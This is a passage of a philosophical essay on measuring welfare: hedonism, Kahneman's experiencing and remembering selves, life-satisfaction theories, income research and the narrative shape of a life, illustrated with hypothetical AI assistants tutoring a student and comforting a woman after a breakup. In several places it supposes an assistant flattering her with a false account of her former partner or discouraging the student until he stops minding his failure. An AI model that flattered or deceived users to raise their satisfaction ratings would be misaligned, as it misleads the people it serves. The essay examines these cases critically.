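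The philosopher Fred Feldman, who defends a form of hedonism, accepts the awkward conclusion in a similar case. *What is this thing called happiness?*, Gregory's (2014) review of Feldman's book of the same name, describes a person who takes great pleasure in repeatedly pushing a rock up a hill, but only because of brainwashing. Feldman thinks this person's life is going well and tries to explain away the intuition that it isn't.

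Gregory replies that Feldman has defended only half of his view. The case of the rock bears on whether all happiness contributes to welfare. Feldman also holds that nothing else does, which is the claim the experience machine is meant to refute, but he says almost nothing about liberty, knowledge, friendship or achievement. Gregory finds a possible compromise suggested in some of Feldman's remarks, on which knowledge and friendship have no value in themselves but make the pleasure people take in them more valuable. If so, two moments could feel exactly the same but contribute different amounts to welfare, and a record of feelings would not be enough to measure it.

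The hedonist replies weaken the experience machine objection, but they don't show that only feelings matter. The weaker claim that how life feels is part of how well it goes remains defensible. That claim is enough to give an assistant a reason to relieve the woman's distress at one in the morning, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may do so by telling her something false about her former partner.

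### What people learn afterwards

Alexandrova's main objection concerns information that becomes available only later. She imagines feeling elated at a rival's failure and afterwards being ashamed of it. Looking back, she might decide that she had not really been happy, because being morally satisfied with herself is part of what she means by happiness. A mountaineer may conclude that a long, gruelling expedition was as good as life gets, however he would have rated his experience on the mountain. In a case she takes from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman is happy with a partner and later discovers that he was using her all along. She might say that she had been happy but not doing well, or that she had not been happy either.

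Kahneman could answer that shame is unpleasant, so it lowers the total when it occurs. Alexandrova finds this reply inadequate because the person in her example reports that she feels bad now and also judges that she was not happy then. A later drop in the record does not capture that judgement.

Alexandrova can accept that the earlier pleasure occurred, because her argument is about subjective well-being, which psychologists usually take to include a person's judgement of their life as well as their feelings. Researchers who study it often justify their approach by saying that each person is the best judge of their own well-being. She points out that a fixed rule of equal weights is hard to reconcile with this. A man who values his family above his garden may want an hour with his children to count for more than an equally pleasant hour of gardening. A hedonist can reject the authority of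 such judgements, but then has to defend hedonism without appealing to what people think about their own lives.

The mountaineer's case also reveals a limit of the argument from misremembering. Most students in the cold-water experiment wrongly believed that the long trial had caused less discomfort. The mountaineer, however, may remember perfectly well that he was cold and exhausted. He is judging what the expedition was worth to him, and a better memory of the cold would not correct that judgement. Evidence that people misremember how an episode felt therefore justifies overruling them about the feeling, but not automatically about whether the episode was worthwhile.

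Alexandrova concludes that the right measure depends on the situation. For a painful medical procedure, feelings may be all that matters, so objective happiness is the right standard. In courts and prisons, fairness matters more. For the question of whether disabled people need more social workers, feelings matter alongside dignity and autonomy. There, she suggests, researchers could review a person's recorded feelings with them and let them revise the record in light of their values. An algebra lesson has little in common with a colonoscopy, because people take the lesson to learn something.

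### Recording the moments

To measure momentary experience, researchers need a question that people can answer about each moment. Kahneman understood instant utility as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt the current experience. Zimmerman, in *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?*, another review of Feldman's book, reports Feldman's objection that some people thrive on change and would be unhappy if even an enjoyable experience continued. Others may be curious and want an unpleasant experience to continue. Gregory mentions Feldman's example of Brett, a racing driver who will be happy only if his car's position changes. Alexandrova adds that someone may find a drug-induced high pleasant and still want to escape it.

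These cases count against one way of measuring instant utility, but not against the rule of addition. Feldman uses a similar rule. He takes a person's happiness at a moment to be the sum of how pleased or displeased they are about each thing they are thinking of, and then adds up these totals over time. On his theory, a student who finds an exercise tiring but is delighted to be getting it right could be happy while working on it.

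Zimmerman finds Feldman's theory largely convincing but doubts that any pleasure is instantaneous, or that anyone can measure happiness precisely enough to add it up. He also imagines Joe, who takes pleasure in something and is equally displeased with himself for enjoying it. On Feldman's theory, Joe's pleasure and displeasure add up to zero, but Zimmerman is inclined to think that Joe is unhappy. The same problem could arise for the woman after her breakup if she enjoys hearing an assistant criticise her former partner and dislikes herself for enjoying it.

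Addition also depends on the zero point. If what the student calls −1 is actually neutral, the extra ten minutes of lesson B did not make him worse off. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure to temperature. If a person puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different conditions can produce a neutral feeling, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that the feeling itself is recognisable and constant. They admit that the scale probably shifts between very different stages of life, such as infancy and adulthood.

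In experience sampling, participants carry a device that prompts them at random moments during the day to report what they are doing and how they feel. Researchers can then calculate what share of their time people spend in a good or bad mood. Because the answers concern the present, they avoid the errors of memory. But the interruptions are a burden, and many people drop out or never agree to take part.

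Kahneman and others developed the day reconstruction method as a cheaper substitute and used it in the Texas study of working women. Participants write a short diary of the previous day, divided into episodes. For each episode, they say when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with, and they rate various feelings from 0 to 6. The women's average enjoyment was 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when the only activity was dealing with the boss. Women whose jobs involved high time pressure enjoyed work less (2.88) than those under low time pressure (3.96).

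This method still relies on memory, but of specific episodes from the day before. Kahneman and Riis report that it reproduced the distribution of feelings and the daily rhythms found in earlier experience sampling. That is good evidence that the method works for group averages, but weaker evidence that any one woman's diary matches what she felt. The method also picked up differences that global questions would miss. Income correlated .20 with life satisfaction but only .05 with enjoyment during the day. Overall evaluations of life correlated .38 with feelings on the day in question, though a single day is a small sample of a person's life, which alone would keep the correlation low.

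Some researchers do not favour measures of the moment. In *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation*, Broekharst, Bloem and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches: physiological indicators, ratings of the peak and end, tests of whether people approach or avoid something, and later ratings of an event's impact. They found drawbacks in all four and judged the later ratings most promising, partly because physiological indicators capture only momentary effects, while illness usually has lasting ones. But they acknowledge that repeated measurement, the basis of experience sampling, would help. They drew their conclusion from a review of arguments, not a trial of the four methods, and it concerns what would suit health economics as economists now practise it.

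Sampling and day reconstruction are useful for studying an assistant because both can take place outside the conversation. A company could ask volunteers to reconstruct a day when they used the assistant, so nobody would have to rate their mood while describing a breakup. The reconstruction would also cover the hours after they closed the app.

### Dolan's defence of experience

In July 2022, at a conference on wellbeing research, Kahneman said he no longer regarded experience as the whole answer, because people want life satisfaction. Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, disagreed from the audience. He first questioned whether people do want it. Of a few hundred students at his university, 60 percent said they would choose high life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness, but 40 percent chose happiness. Dolan did not claim the sample was representative.

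He mainly argued that people's wants are a poor test of welfare in any case. Kahneman and others had shown over many years that people are bad at predicting how they will feel. If someone pursues a goal because they expect it to make them happy, and it doesn't, their wanting it is no evidence that it did them good. Data on experience can reveal such mistakes, while a measure of how far people achieve their goals would count them as successes.

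There is considerable evidence that people mispredict how experiences will feel. Kahneman and colleagues note that most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not particularly happy. They suggest that people judge a long-lasting state by the transition into it, imagining the accident instead of the years that follow. The student may be doing something similar if he judges half an hour of hints by the moment when the assistant declines to give him the answer.

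Kahneman described a related puzzle at the same conference. Suppose someone needs a painful injection every day and never gets used to it. People would pay different amounts to cut the number of injections from 20 to 15 and from 10 to 5, although each reduction spares them five equally painful injections. The amounts they would pay do not match what they would feel.

Dolan's defence works best for goals that people hold because of how they expect to feel. The woman wants to hear that her partner was entirely to blame because she thinks it will stop the distress. She could be wrong, and her moods over the following week would help show whether she was. The defence is weaker in van Gogh's case, because he may have known that painting would make him miserable and wanted to paint anyway. If so, he made no error of prediction, and the defence gives no reason to set his goal aside. Anyone who says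 he would have been better off contented has to assume that welfare consists in how life feels, and the experience machine puts that assumption in doubt.

Kahneman answered that he did not even know what it would mean to try to maximise experience over the long term. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that people wouldn't know how to do it, since memories are all they keep. This is a difficulty for one person planning a life, but less of one for a company with many users. The company could compare how thousands of people felt in the days after an assistant comforted them, questioned them or gave them an answer, and find patterns that none of them could have learned from their own memories.

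## The argument that people's own evaluation of their lives measures welfare

Kahneman once held the view that Dolan defended against him. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience* reports a lecture in which he called remembered utility a poor guide and hoped that measures of experience would one day be good enough for policy. In 2022 he recalled that, at the time, he had taken experience to be reality and people's evaluations of it to be biased judgements.

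By December 2010, Kahneman could no longer equate well-being with experienced utility, as he told Jarden (2011) in *An Interview with Daniel Kahneman*. He said life satisfaction was the goal people cared about most, and that a measure of well-being has to respond to what people want. He called his new position a hybrid model because he was interested in both experienced utility and life satisfaction. Eight years later, on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, he said he had left happiness research partly because he had wanted to study how to maximise experience, but people seemed to want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives.

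In 2018 the newspaper Haaretz reported in a headline that Daniel Kahneman had given up on happiness. He corrected this at a 2022 conference, saying that he had given up on happiness "as the solution" but had not adopted life evaluation in its place. He had become "totally puzzled and baffled" and had moved on to other things. Citing him as a convert to life satisfaction therefore overstates his position. His reason for doubting that experience measures welfare was a claim about what people want, which is not enough to make the philosophical case for life satisfaction.

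### From a person's standards to a verdict on a life

That case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What is good for a person has to answer to that person's own standards.
2. People apply those standards to their lives, or to large parts of them such as a marriage or a career, and not to single moments.
3. When someone sincerely judges their life by their own standards and knows the relevant facts, nobody else has the authority to overrule them.
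4. Therefore, a person's welfare depends on how well they judge their life to be going.

Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, calls the idea behind the first premise subjectivism, the view that each person decides what makes their own life go well. It is odd to tell someone that you have made them better off when they don't think their life has improved. Plant gives the example of a painter, like the van Gogh of legend, who is poor, rejected and miserable but still judges that his life goes better than it would if he became an accountant. Plant classes hedonism as objectivist because it implies that the painter would be better off as a happier accountant, whatever he thinks, though philosophers often call it subjective because pleasure is in the mind.

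Derek Parfit's case of addiction, which Plant quotes, is a problem for someone who accepts the first premise but would give people what they want instead of appealing to life satisfaction. You receive a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. You have a lifetime's supply, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If welfare were the sum of your fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, the drug would improve your life, which is hard to believe. Parfit therefore separated local desires from global ones, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. In this case, you have no global desire to be an addict. Plant argues that a theory which counts only global desires implies the same conclusions about welfare as a life-satisfaction theory, and may be the same theory.

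The student's wish to have the answer tonight is a local desire. If he also wants to become an engineer, that is a global one, and an assistant that treats every request as evidence of what he thinks good for him will miss it. (He may have no such ambition, of course, and then the argument gives the assistant no reason to prefer hints.)

The second premise is less secure. A migraine can be dreadful for an afternoon without changing the sufferer's judgement that her life is going well, yet it still seems bad for her. The same may be true of the woman who writes to an assistant at one in the morning. A year later, that night may be too small a part of her life to change how she judges it. If welfare consisted only in her judgement, an assistant that relieved her distress would have done her no good unless the relief had further effects. A defender could reply that a careful judge would give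 the night some small weight. But that weight would come from how the night felt, so the theory would depend on the experiencing self after all.

### What "informed" and "autonomous" add to a survey answer

Researchers usually measure life satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. Plant notes that people generally take 30 seconds or less to answer. The answer may be sincere, but the researcher can't tell from it whether the person is mistaken about their life or where their standards came from.

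The philosopher L. W. Sumner, probably the leading defender of life-satisfaction theories, therefore adds two conditions. He identifies welfare with authentic happiness, which requires a person to be informed and autonomous (Petersen 2008, *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*). A person is informed if their satisfaction does not rest on false beliefs about the parts of life that clearly matter to them, and they know enough when no further information would change their evaluation. To be autonomous, they must also have standards that do not come from something like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. For animals and young children, who cannot meet these conditions, Sumner requires only the capacity to find life agreeable or disagreeable.

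The information condition responds to cases like that of a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling. He would have scored high on a survey, but Sumner denies that his contentment settles how well he was doing. If the businessman had learned the truth, he could have concluded that his life had been a farce or that it had been great anyway, and Sumner leaves that judgment to him.

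Under Sumner's condition, the contentment of the student who copied down the answers has authority only if he would still be content with his education after discovering that he could not solve an equation. The condition also stops an assistant from raising welfare just by telling people better stories. If a flattering account of the woman's relationship satisfies her, her satisfaction has no authority if the truth would change her verdict. Without the condition, the flattering account would benefit her as much as a true one that she found equally satisfying.

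Petersen is not convinced. If the businessman would rather not know the truth because it would put his pleasant life at risk, Petersen thinks more people would hesitate to deny that he was doing well. He also imagines a stranger who points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. Your terror rested on a false belief about something that mattered to you, so on Petersen's reading of Sumner it did not count as negative welfare while it lasted. That is hard to accept. If the woman despairs because she wrongly believes that nobody will ever love her again, her despair is still bad for her. The information condition is much more plausible as a test of whether someone's verdict on their life has authority than as a test of whether their suffering is bad for them.

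It is also unclear how much control the authenticity condition leaves to the person. Sumner lets people decide how much a discovered falsehood matters, so Bognar may be right in *Authentic Happiness* (2010) that Sumner's account of authenticity leads to an extreme form of subjectivism. On that account, a man who decides that no deception matters is as well off as he says he is.

Another way to strengthen the survey answer is to look at the values behind it. In *Books & Papers*, a summary of her own work, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius writes that people who want to help others should learn how those others' values fit together and what success would mean to them. She asks helpers to be humble, because people tend to assume they know what is good for someone else. Porchlight Books' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* summarizes her theory as the view that lives go well to the extent that people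 succeed in what matters to them emotionally, reflectively and over the long term. On this view, the student who values understanding has to achieve it, because being satisfied is neither necessary nor sufficient for a life to go well.

The word "emotionally" gives feelings a part in the theory too. The review of *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions what part they play when feeling and judgement conflict. Tiberius holds that people do better at meeting their aims when their emotions, desires and judgements fit together. The reviewer replies that someone, such as a strong-willed ascetic, may truly value what they judge to be valuable but be temperamentally unable to feel accordingly. The theory is attractive for an assistant because it explains why the student's complaint in the twelfth minute doesn't settle what he values. However, the assistant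 would need much longer than 30 seconds to find out what he does value.

### What people say they would choose

Kahneman's claim that people want life satisfaction is partly a claim about what they choose. Dolan's informal sample of students supports it only weakly, since 40 percent chose day-to-day happiness over high life satisfaction. This result does not count against the philosophical argument, because someone in the 40 percent may judge a life mainly by how it feels from day to day, and under premise 1 we should respect that standard like any other.

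Larger studies have mostly compared happiness with other goods. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, asked people to consider pairs of options, such as a better-paid job that left less time for sleep and a worse-paid one that left more, and to say which they would choose and which would bring them greater well-being. The two answers usually agreed. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain the systematic exceptions. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?*, put choices between whole lives to nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States. Most chose the happier life over one with more of something else, such as income, though a considerable number preferred to be healthy.

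These choices are hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they have a real job offer. The choices also don't show what people want when they say they want satisfaction. A man who hopes for a good marriage usually wants the marriage itself, and a high rating of his life would be a sign that he had it. If a pill could raise the rating without improving the marriage, he would have little reason to take it. So even if a large majority chose life satisfaction, that would better support a theory like Tiberius's, on which people benefit from succeeding at what they value, than the view that they benefit from being satisfied.

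### Income and the two measures

Income became the best-known case in which life evaluations and reports of emotion seem to diverge. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone poll of Americans from 2008 and 2009. People evaluated their lives by placing themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They reported their emotions by answering yes or no to whether they had felt, for example, enjoyment, worry or stress the previous day.

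People's position on the ladder rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with a similar gain. People with household incomes above $120,000 placed themselves about 0.23 higher than people with incomes between $90,000 and $120,000. Emotions also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year, and the two richest groups did not differ emotionally. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

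Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used smartphone experience sampling to collect about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults, who rated their feelings on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". The sample was not representative. Average feeling rose with the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below. He argued that the earlier poll could not register improvement because its questions were yes-or-no. In that poll, even among the poorest respondents, more than 70 percent of answers about positive feelings were already at the top of the scale.

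Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the smartphone data and found the plateau, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. Their unhappiness fell as income rose to about $100,000 and then hardly changed. *Income and emotional well-being*, the resulting paper, suggests that money may not relieve the miseries that remain, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Among happier people, feelings kept improving with income, and in the happiest group they improved faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had identified unhappy people well but could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy, so their result was about unhappiness.

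The remaining divergence is smaller. In Killingsworth's data, income correlated weakly with both life satisfaction (.17) and momentary feeling (.09). Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Other studies disagree about whether income is related to daily feeling at all. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* describes analyses of U.S. time-use surveys and a German survey that found no relationship. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, links economic growth to better emotions as well as greater satisfaction. It used graded questions about several emotions, and suggests that cruder measures may explain some of the earlier weak results.

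Researchers can easily lose track of whether they have asked the experiencing self or the remembering self. In 2024 Killingsworth published a study of the very rich. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that people worth millions or billions rated their life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* quotes the comment that these results count against the worry "that we're not chasing what really makes us happy". But the ratings are evaluations, and they would look the same if the rich enjoyed their days no more than anyone else and rated their lives highly because they were rich.

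Unemployment gives a sharper contrast. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel, Schöb and Weimann (2010) used the day reconstruction method and found that unemployed people felt about as good over the day as people with jobs. They felt worse during comparable activities but spent less time working, which is unpleasant. Yet unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, and they are often desperate to find work. A hedonist could say that they overrate what a job would do for them. A life-satisfaction theorist would say that they have lost something they value and that pleasant experiences don't replace it. The data are compatible with both views, because a difference between two measures doesn't show which one measures welfare.

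### Attention and mood

A person's evaluation of their life should have authority only if it does not depend on what happened to be on their mind when they gave it. In 1998 Schkade and Kahneman asked about 2,000 students in California and the Midwest to rate their satisfaction with life. The ratings did not differ between the regions, but students in both places expected Californians to be more satisfied. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the students were right that Californians like their climate better but wrong to think that climate affects how people evaluate their lives overall. Kahneman and Schkade called this tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is attending to the focusing illusion.

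The students in this study showed the illusion when they made predictions about other people, but their ratings of their own lives showed no sign of it. The study is therefore better evidence against choosing a life by imagining one feature of it than against asking people how their lives are going. But the same mechanism could distort a person's own rating if something first draws their attention to one part of their life. If an assistant asked the woman to rate her life after an hour of talking about her breakup, her answer would probably reflect the breakup more than the rest of her life.

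Kahneman and Deaton's data suggest that ordinary moods have a limited effect on where people place themselves on the ladder. People reported better emotions and much less stress at weekends, yet those interviewed at a weekend placed themselves no higher. But people who had had a headache the day before placed themselves about half a rung lower, after allowing for income and other circumstances. The pain may have affected their judgement, or people who often have headaches may have harder lives.

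Life satisfaction is also stable. Kahneman told Jarden that national figures change very little from year to year, and that genes account for between a third and a half of the variation between people. Passing moods could hardly produce that pattern. But the stability also worried him, because a measure that barely changes may miss even large changes in employment across a population. A company would have the same problem, because a month with a good tutor is a small part of a student's life, and the student's honest rating of his whole life might not change even if the month did him a great deal of good.

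Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias offer another reply in an earlier account. They argue that life satisfaction has authority when it rests on the person's values, which are steadier than the impression someone gives an interviewer. This reduces the problem of mood, but it also means discounting many of the survey answers that made life satisfaction easy to measure.

### Lowered, borrowed and missing judgements

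People can also be satisfied because they have stopped expecting anything better. Sumner's examples include the "hopeless beggar" and the "dominated housewife", whose reports of satisfaction we hesitate to accept. He replies with the autonomy condition. Such people may be right about the facts of their lives, but exploitation or indoctrination has lowered their standards, so the judgement is not fully their own. Petersen points out that Sumner never says in detail what autonomy is. Everyone's standards come from somewhere, so a usable theory has to distinguish upbringing from indoctrination. Otherwise, an outsider could dismiss any verdict he disliked as conditioned, and the person would lose the authority that the argument was supposed to protect.

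Conventional standards pose a milder form of the same problem. Kahneman said in 2022 that conventional success largely predicts life satisfaction, while happiness depends mainly on being with people one likes. According to Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy*, he had told Haaretz that satisfaction is based mostly on comparisons. A lawyer who rates her life highly because her classmates earn less may be applying a standard she has never examined. The defender can reply that she is free to examine it, and that if she still endorses it afterwards, it is hers wherever it came from. That is a fair answer for someone who has examined her standard, but most people who fill in a survey have not examined theirs.

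An assistant can itself lower someone's standards. Suppose a tutor keeps telling the struggling student that some people aren't made for mathematics. He may stop minding that he can't do algebra and become more satisfied with his schooling. His rating would go up, but under the autonomy condition it would deserve less trust than before.

A further objection is that people seldom judge their lives as a whole. Plant mentions Fred Feldman's distinction between theories that count only judgements people actually make and theories that count the judgement someone would make if asked. If only actual judgements count, a cheerful gardener who never reflects on her life has no level of welfare, which can't be right. If hypothetical judgements count, she has one, but it may depend on how and when someone asks her. She might rate her life 8 when she compares it with her mother's and 6 when she compares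 it with what she had hoped for at twenty, and nothing about her life determines which comparison is correct. A theory of value fulfilment avoids some of these problems, because the gardener can care about her garden and succeed with it without ever rating her life.

Plant thinks subjectivism should give way to an objectivist theory and is sympathetic to hedonism, but he still thinks it is worth asking people about life satisfaction. The question is quick to answer, whereas reconstructing a day takes about 40 minutes. It also lets people apply their own standards, which may matter for democratic reasons even if they are wrong about what is good for them. Since most theories of well-being imply broadly similar judgments about which lives go better, a measure that suits one theory can serve as a rough guide for the others.

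### A life and an episode

Kahneman uses "remembering self" both for the person who rates a colonoscopy and for the person who says how their life is going. He told Jarden that he arrived at the term after noticing that people have to look back to answer well-being surveys, as they did in his pain experiments. The two judgements differ, though, because a minute-by-minute record can show that the patient misreported his pain but not that the painter is wrong. The painter, like the mountaineer after his gruelling expedition, is judging what something is worth to him.

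The peak-end rule and duration neglect are therefore evidence against remembered utility as a measure of experience, but they do not refute life satisfaction as a measure of welfare. How much they weaken it depends on the standard by which a person judges her life. If she thinks a good life is one that feels good, she has to rely on memory to judge her own, so misjudging how long the good and bad periods lasted can make her evaluation wrong. But if she cares mainly about raising her children well, she can make the same errors and still be right about how her life is going.

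The distinction also limits what a company can claim its users' ratings show. When the student gives a lesson five stars, he is evaluating half an hour, and he doesn't know whether he could now solve the next problem alone. Sumner and Tiberius argue for the authority of his judgment about his life when he is informed and judging by his own values. The company can learn very little about that judgment from a five-star rating.

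## The argument from the shape of a life

Hedonists judge a life by adding up the pleasure and pain in its moments, and life-satisfaction theorists judge it by the person's own assessment. Some philosophers think both views leave out how the parts of a life relate to one another, which can itself be good for the person. If they are right, two people could be equally well off at every corresponding moment and one could still have the better life.

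### Two lives with the same moments

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and after years of setbacks reaches success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides into disaster and a miserable old age. He stipulates that every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the two lives contain the same total good. He thinks most people would still call the improving life better, by which he means better for the person living it, not more enjoyable to read about.

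Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes a numerical version of the argument from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Two lives each have five periods of twenty years. In one, well-being rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and then 90. In the other, it starts at 90 and falls by the same steps to 10. Both add up to 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, and anyone who judges lives by their totals would have to call it the better life.

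Velleman also argues from how people think about the early years of a life. If well-being simply added up, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value the life could have. But nobody reading the first chapters of a biography thinks, "He's already fifteen years to the good". This argument is weaker than the comparison of lives. A hedonist can reply that readers overlook those years because they are waiting to see what happens next. If a child dies at fifteen, it surely matters that the fifteen years were happy.

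### Why the order seems to matter

The simplest explanation is that good things count for more when they come later. The philosopher Michael Slote suggests something like this. He compares a politician who spends years out of power and then does great things in office until he dies with one who achieves as much when young, loses power and never regains it. Slote expects people to think the first man more fortunate.

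Velleman agrees, but he doubts that timing is the reason. Suppose a man knows only that he will have ten successful years, and can choose to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects the man wouldn't care which. He would start to care if he learned that the later years would come at the end of a slow rise and the earlier ones would come before a sudden decline.

So on Velleman's view, the value of a success depends on how it relates to other events. The politician's years of struggle could end with an election victory or with a lottery win that lets him retire young. Velleman thinks the election would add more to the value of his life, even if he were equally well off afterwards in both cases, because it would reward his struggles, while the lottery would make them superfluous. Similarly, the student could pass his exam because he had worked out the method, or because the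 exam happened to repeat problems whose answers he had copied. Even if his feelings were the same throughout both cases, only the first would reward his studying in a way that mattered.

Velleman's example of a troubled marriage that matures into a happy one is also meant to show this. He compares it with divorce followed by a happy remarriage, and supposes that the person wishes equally strongly to save the first marriage and to start again with someone else. Each ending then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, so wish fulfilment doesn't favour either life. He is still inclined to prefer the life in which the couple's efforts succeed. But he allows that a failed marriage need not be a waste, because it can teach someone how to make the second succeed. The woman writing to an assistant after her breakup can't change how the relationship ended, but on this view something she does later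 could still affect whether it was a waste.

Connie Rosati gives a more exact account of such relations in the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010). Two events are narratively related if the second can plausibly be seen as affecting the meaning of the first. The second does this by limiting what people can truthfully say in evaluating the first and which emotional responses to the first are appropriate.

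### Whether the moments can still be added

Dorsey sets out Velleman's case against addition in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its moments, then adding up how well off the person was at each moment gives the value of the life.
2. Relations between events, such as effort and reward, help to determine how good the life is.
3. Those relations make no difference to how well off the person is at any single moment.
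4. Therefore, the welfare of a life is not the sum of the welfare of its moments.

For the third step, Velleman appeals to how people talk about the past. If someone's hopes come true in middle age, we may say that this made up for a hard youth, but we don't say that the youth wasn't so hard after all.

Dorsey rejects this step. Winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players, is better for someone who has trained for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and wins it by chance. Dorsey thinks it is better at the moment of winning. If so, each moment's score can include its relations to other events, and the scores can still be added. The two approaches rank lives the same way, so he concludes that the importance of a life's shape doesn't settle whether a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare of its moments. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) also defends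 the view that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments, and aims to answer the complaint that this view neglects narrative.

Dorsey's reply preserves the idea that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in its moments, but not Kahneman's way of measuring those moments. On Dorsey's view, how good the twelfth minute of the lesson was for the student depends partly on what comes of it, and no rating he gives in that minute could reflect that. A hedonist who scores each moment only by how it feels can't use the reply either. So if relations between events matter in themselves, total utility is an incomplete measure of welfare even if Velleman is wrong about the third step.

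### Improvement and connection

Dorsey offers several cases to show that improvement has no value in itself. On one weekend, he has a great time watching football on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. On another, he starts with the hangover and ends with the football. If later goods counted for more, or if improvement were good in itself, the second weekend would be better. Dorsey thinks the order makes very little difference. He says the same of two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure, one with the dial going slowly up and the other with it going slowly down.

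Dorsey also compares two sporting careers. Jack McKeon had moderate success as a baseball manager until he won the World Series in his seventies. John Riggins, an American football player, peaked at about 33 and later became a sports broadcaster. McKeon's life improved for longer, but Dorsey sees no reason to prefer it for that, since both men succeeded at something worthwhile. He concludes that an upward trend is only an imperfect sign that the events of a life are related in valuable ways.

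If the ten easier minutes at the end of lesson B teach the student nothing, Dorsey's view gives no reason to prefer B to lesson A. The student remembers B more favourably because it ends more mildly, but a milder ending isn't an achievement. However, someone who values improvement for its own sake has to count B's improvement in its favour, and then decide whether it outweighs ten extra unpleasant minutes.

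John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter take an intermediate view. They hold that the value of a life depends on the whole pattern of momentary well-being over time, so two people with the same pattern must have equally good lives. Velleman denies this because a politician's well-being could follow the same pattern whether he won an election or the lottery, yet the two lives might not be equally good.

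None of this says which relations are good for a person. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, proposes a formula for the narrative value of an event:

narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which the person deserves success

The goals can be ones the person has at the time or adopts later. People deserve success, in Kauppinen's sense, to the extent that they achieve it through their own abilities. He means the formula as a rough guide, since nobody has a procedure for assigning the numbers. But the multiplication matters, because an event adds nothing if any factor is zero. Someone who devotes great skill to counting blades of grass gains little from succeeding, because the goal is worthless.

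Copying answers in lesson C contributes almost nothing to learning algebra, so it has little narrative value however pleasant it is. But the unpleasantness of lesson A doesn't give it narrative value either. If the student struggles for half an hour and learns nothing he ever uses, the first factor is close to zero. Kauppinen says that, other things being equal, people are better off without failure and hardship.

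### Explaining the preference away

The hedonist Fred Feldman suggests that people who prefer the improving life may be ignoring Velleman's stipulation. They may imagine the person enjoying the improvement, which would raise that life's total. Or they may find the improving life more beautiful, which is a judgement about the life as a story and not about how good it was for the person. Richard Kraut's chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, similarly holds that narrative matters only when it affects experience.

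Kauppinen replies that the improving life still seems preferable to him when he keeps the totals equal and thinks only about what he would want for someone he cares about. He also points out that a life that goes from one success to the next might make a dull story without being any worse for the person. This answers the charge that narrative value is just aesthetic value. The first suggestion is harder to rule out, because people can't easily check what they are imagining.

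Research on how people rate lives offers a psychological explanation. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi report three studies in which participants judged how desirable various lives were. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that had additional, mildly pleasant years. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had additional years that were only moderately bad. This is the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

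Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone lives 30 years at +8 and could live five more at +4. The extra years raise the total from 240 to 260 but lower the average from 8 to about 7.4 and the peak-end score from 8 to 6. A rater who neglects duration will therefore think the extra years made the life worse. The result for terrible lives has the same structure as the cold-water experiment, in which most students chose to repeat the trial with additional, milder pain.

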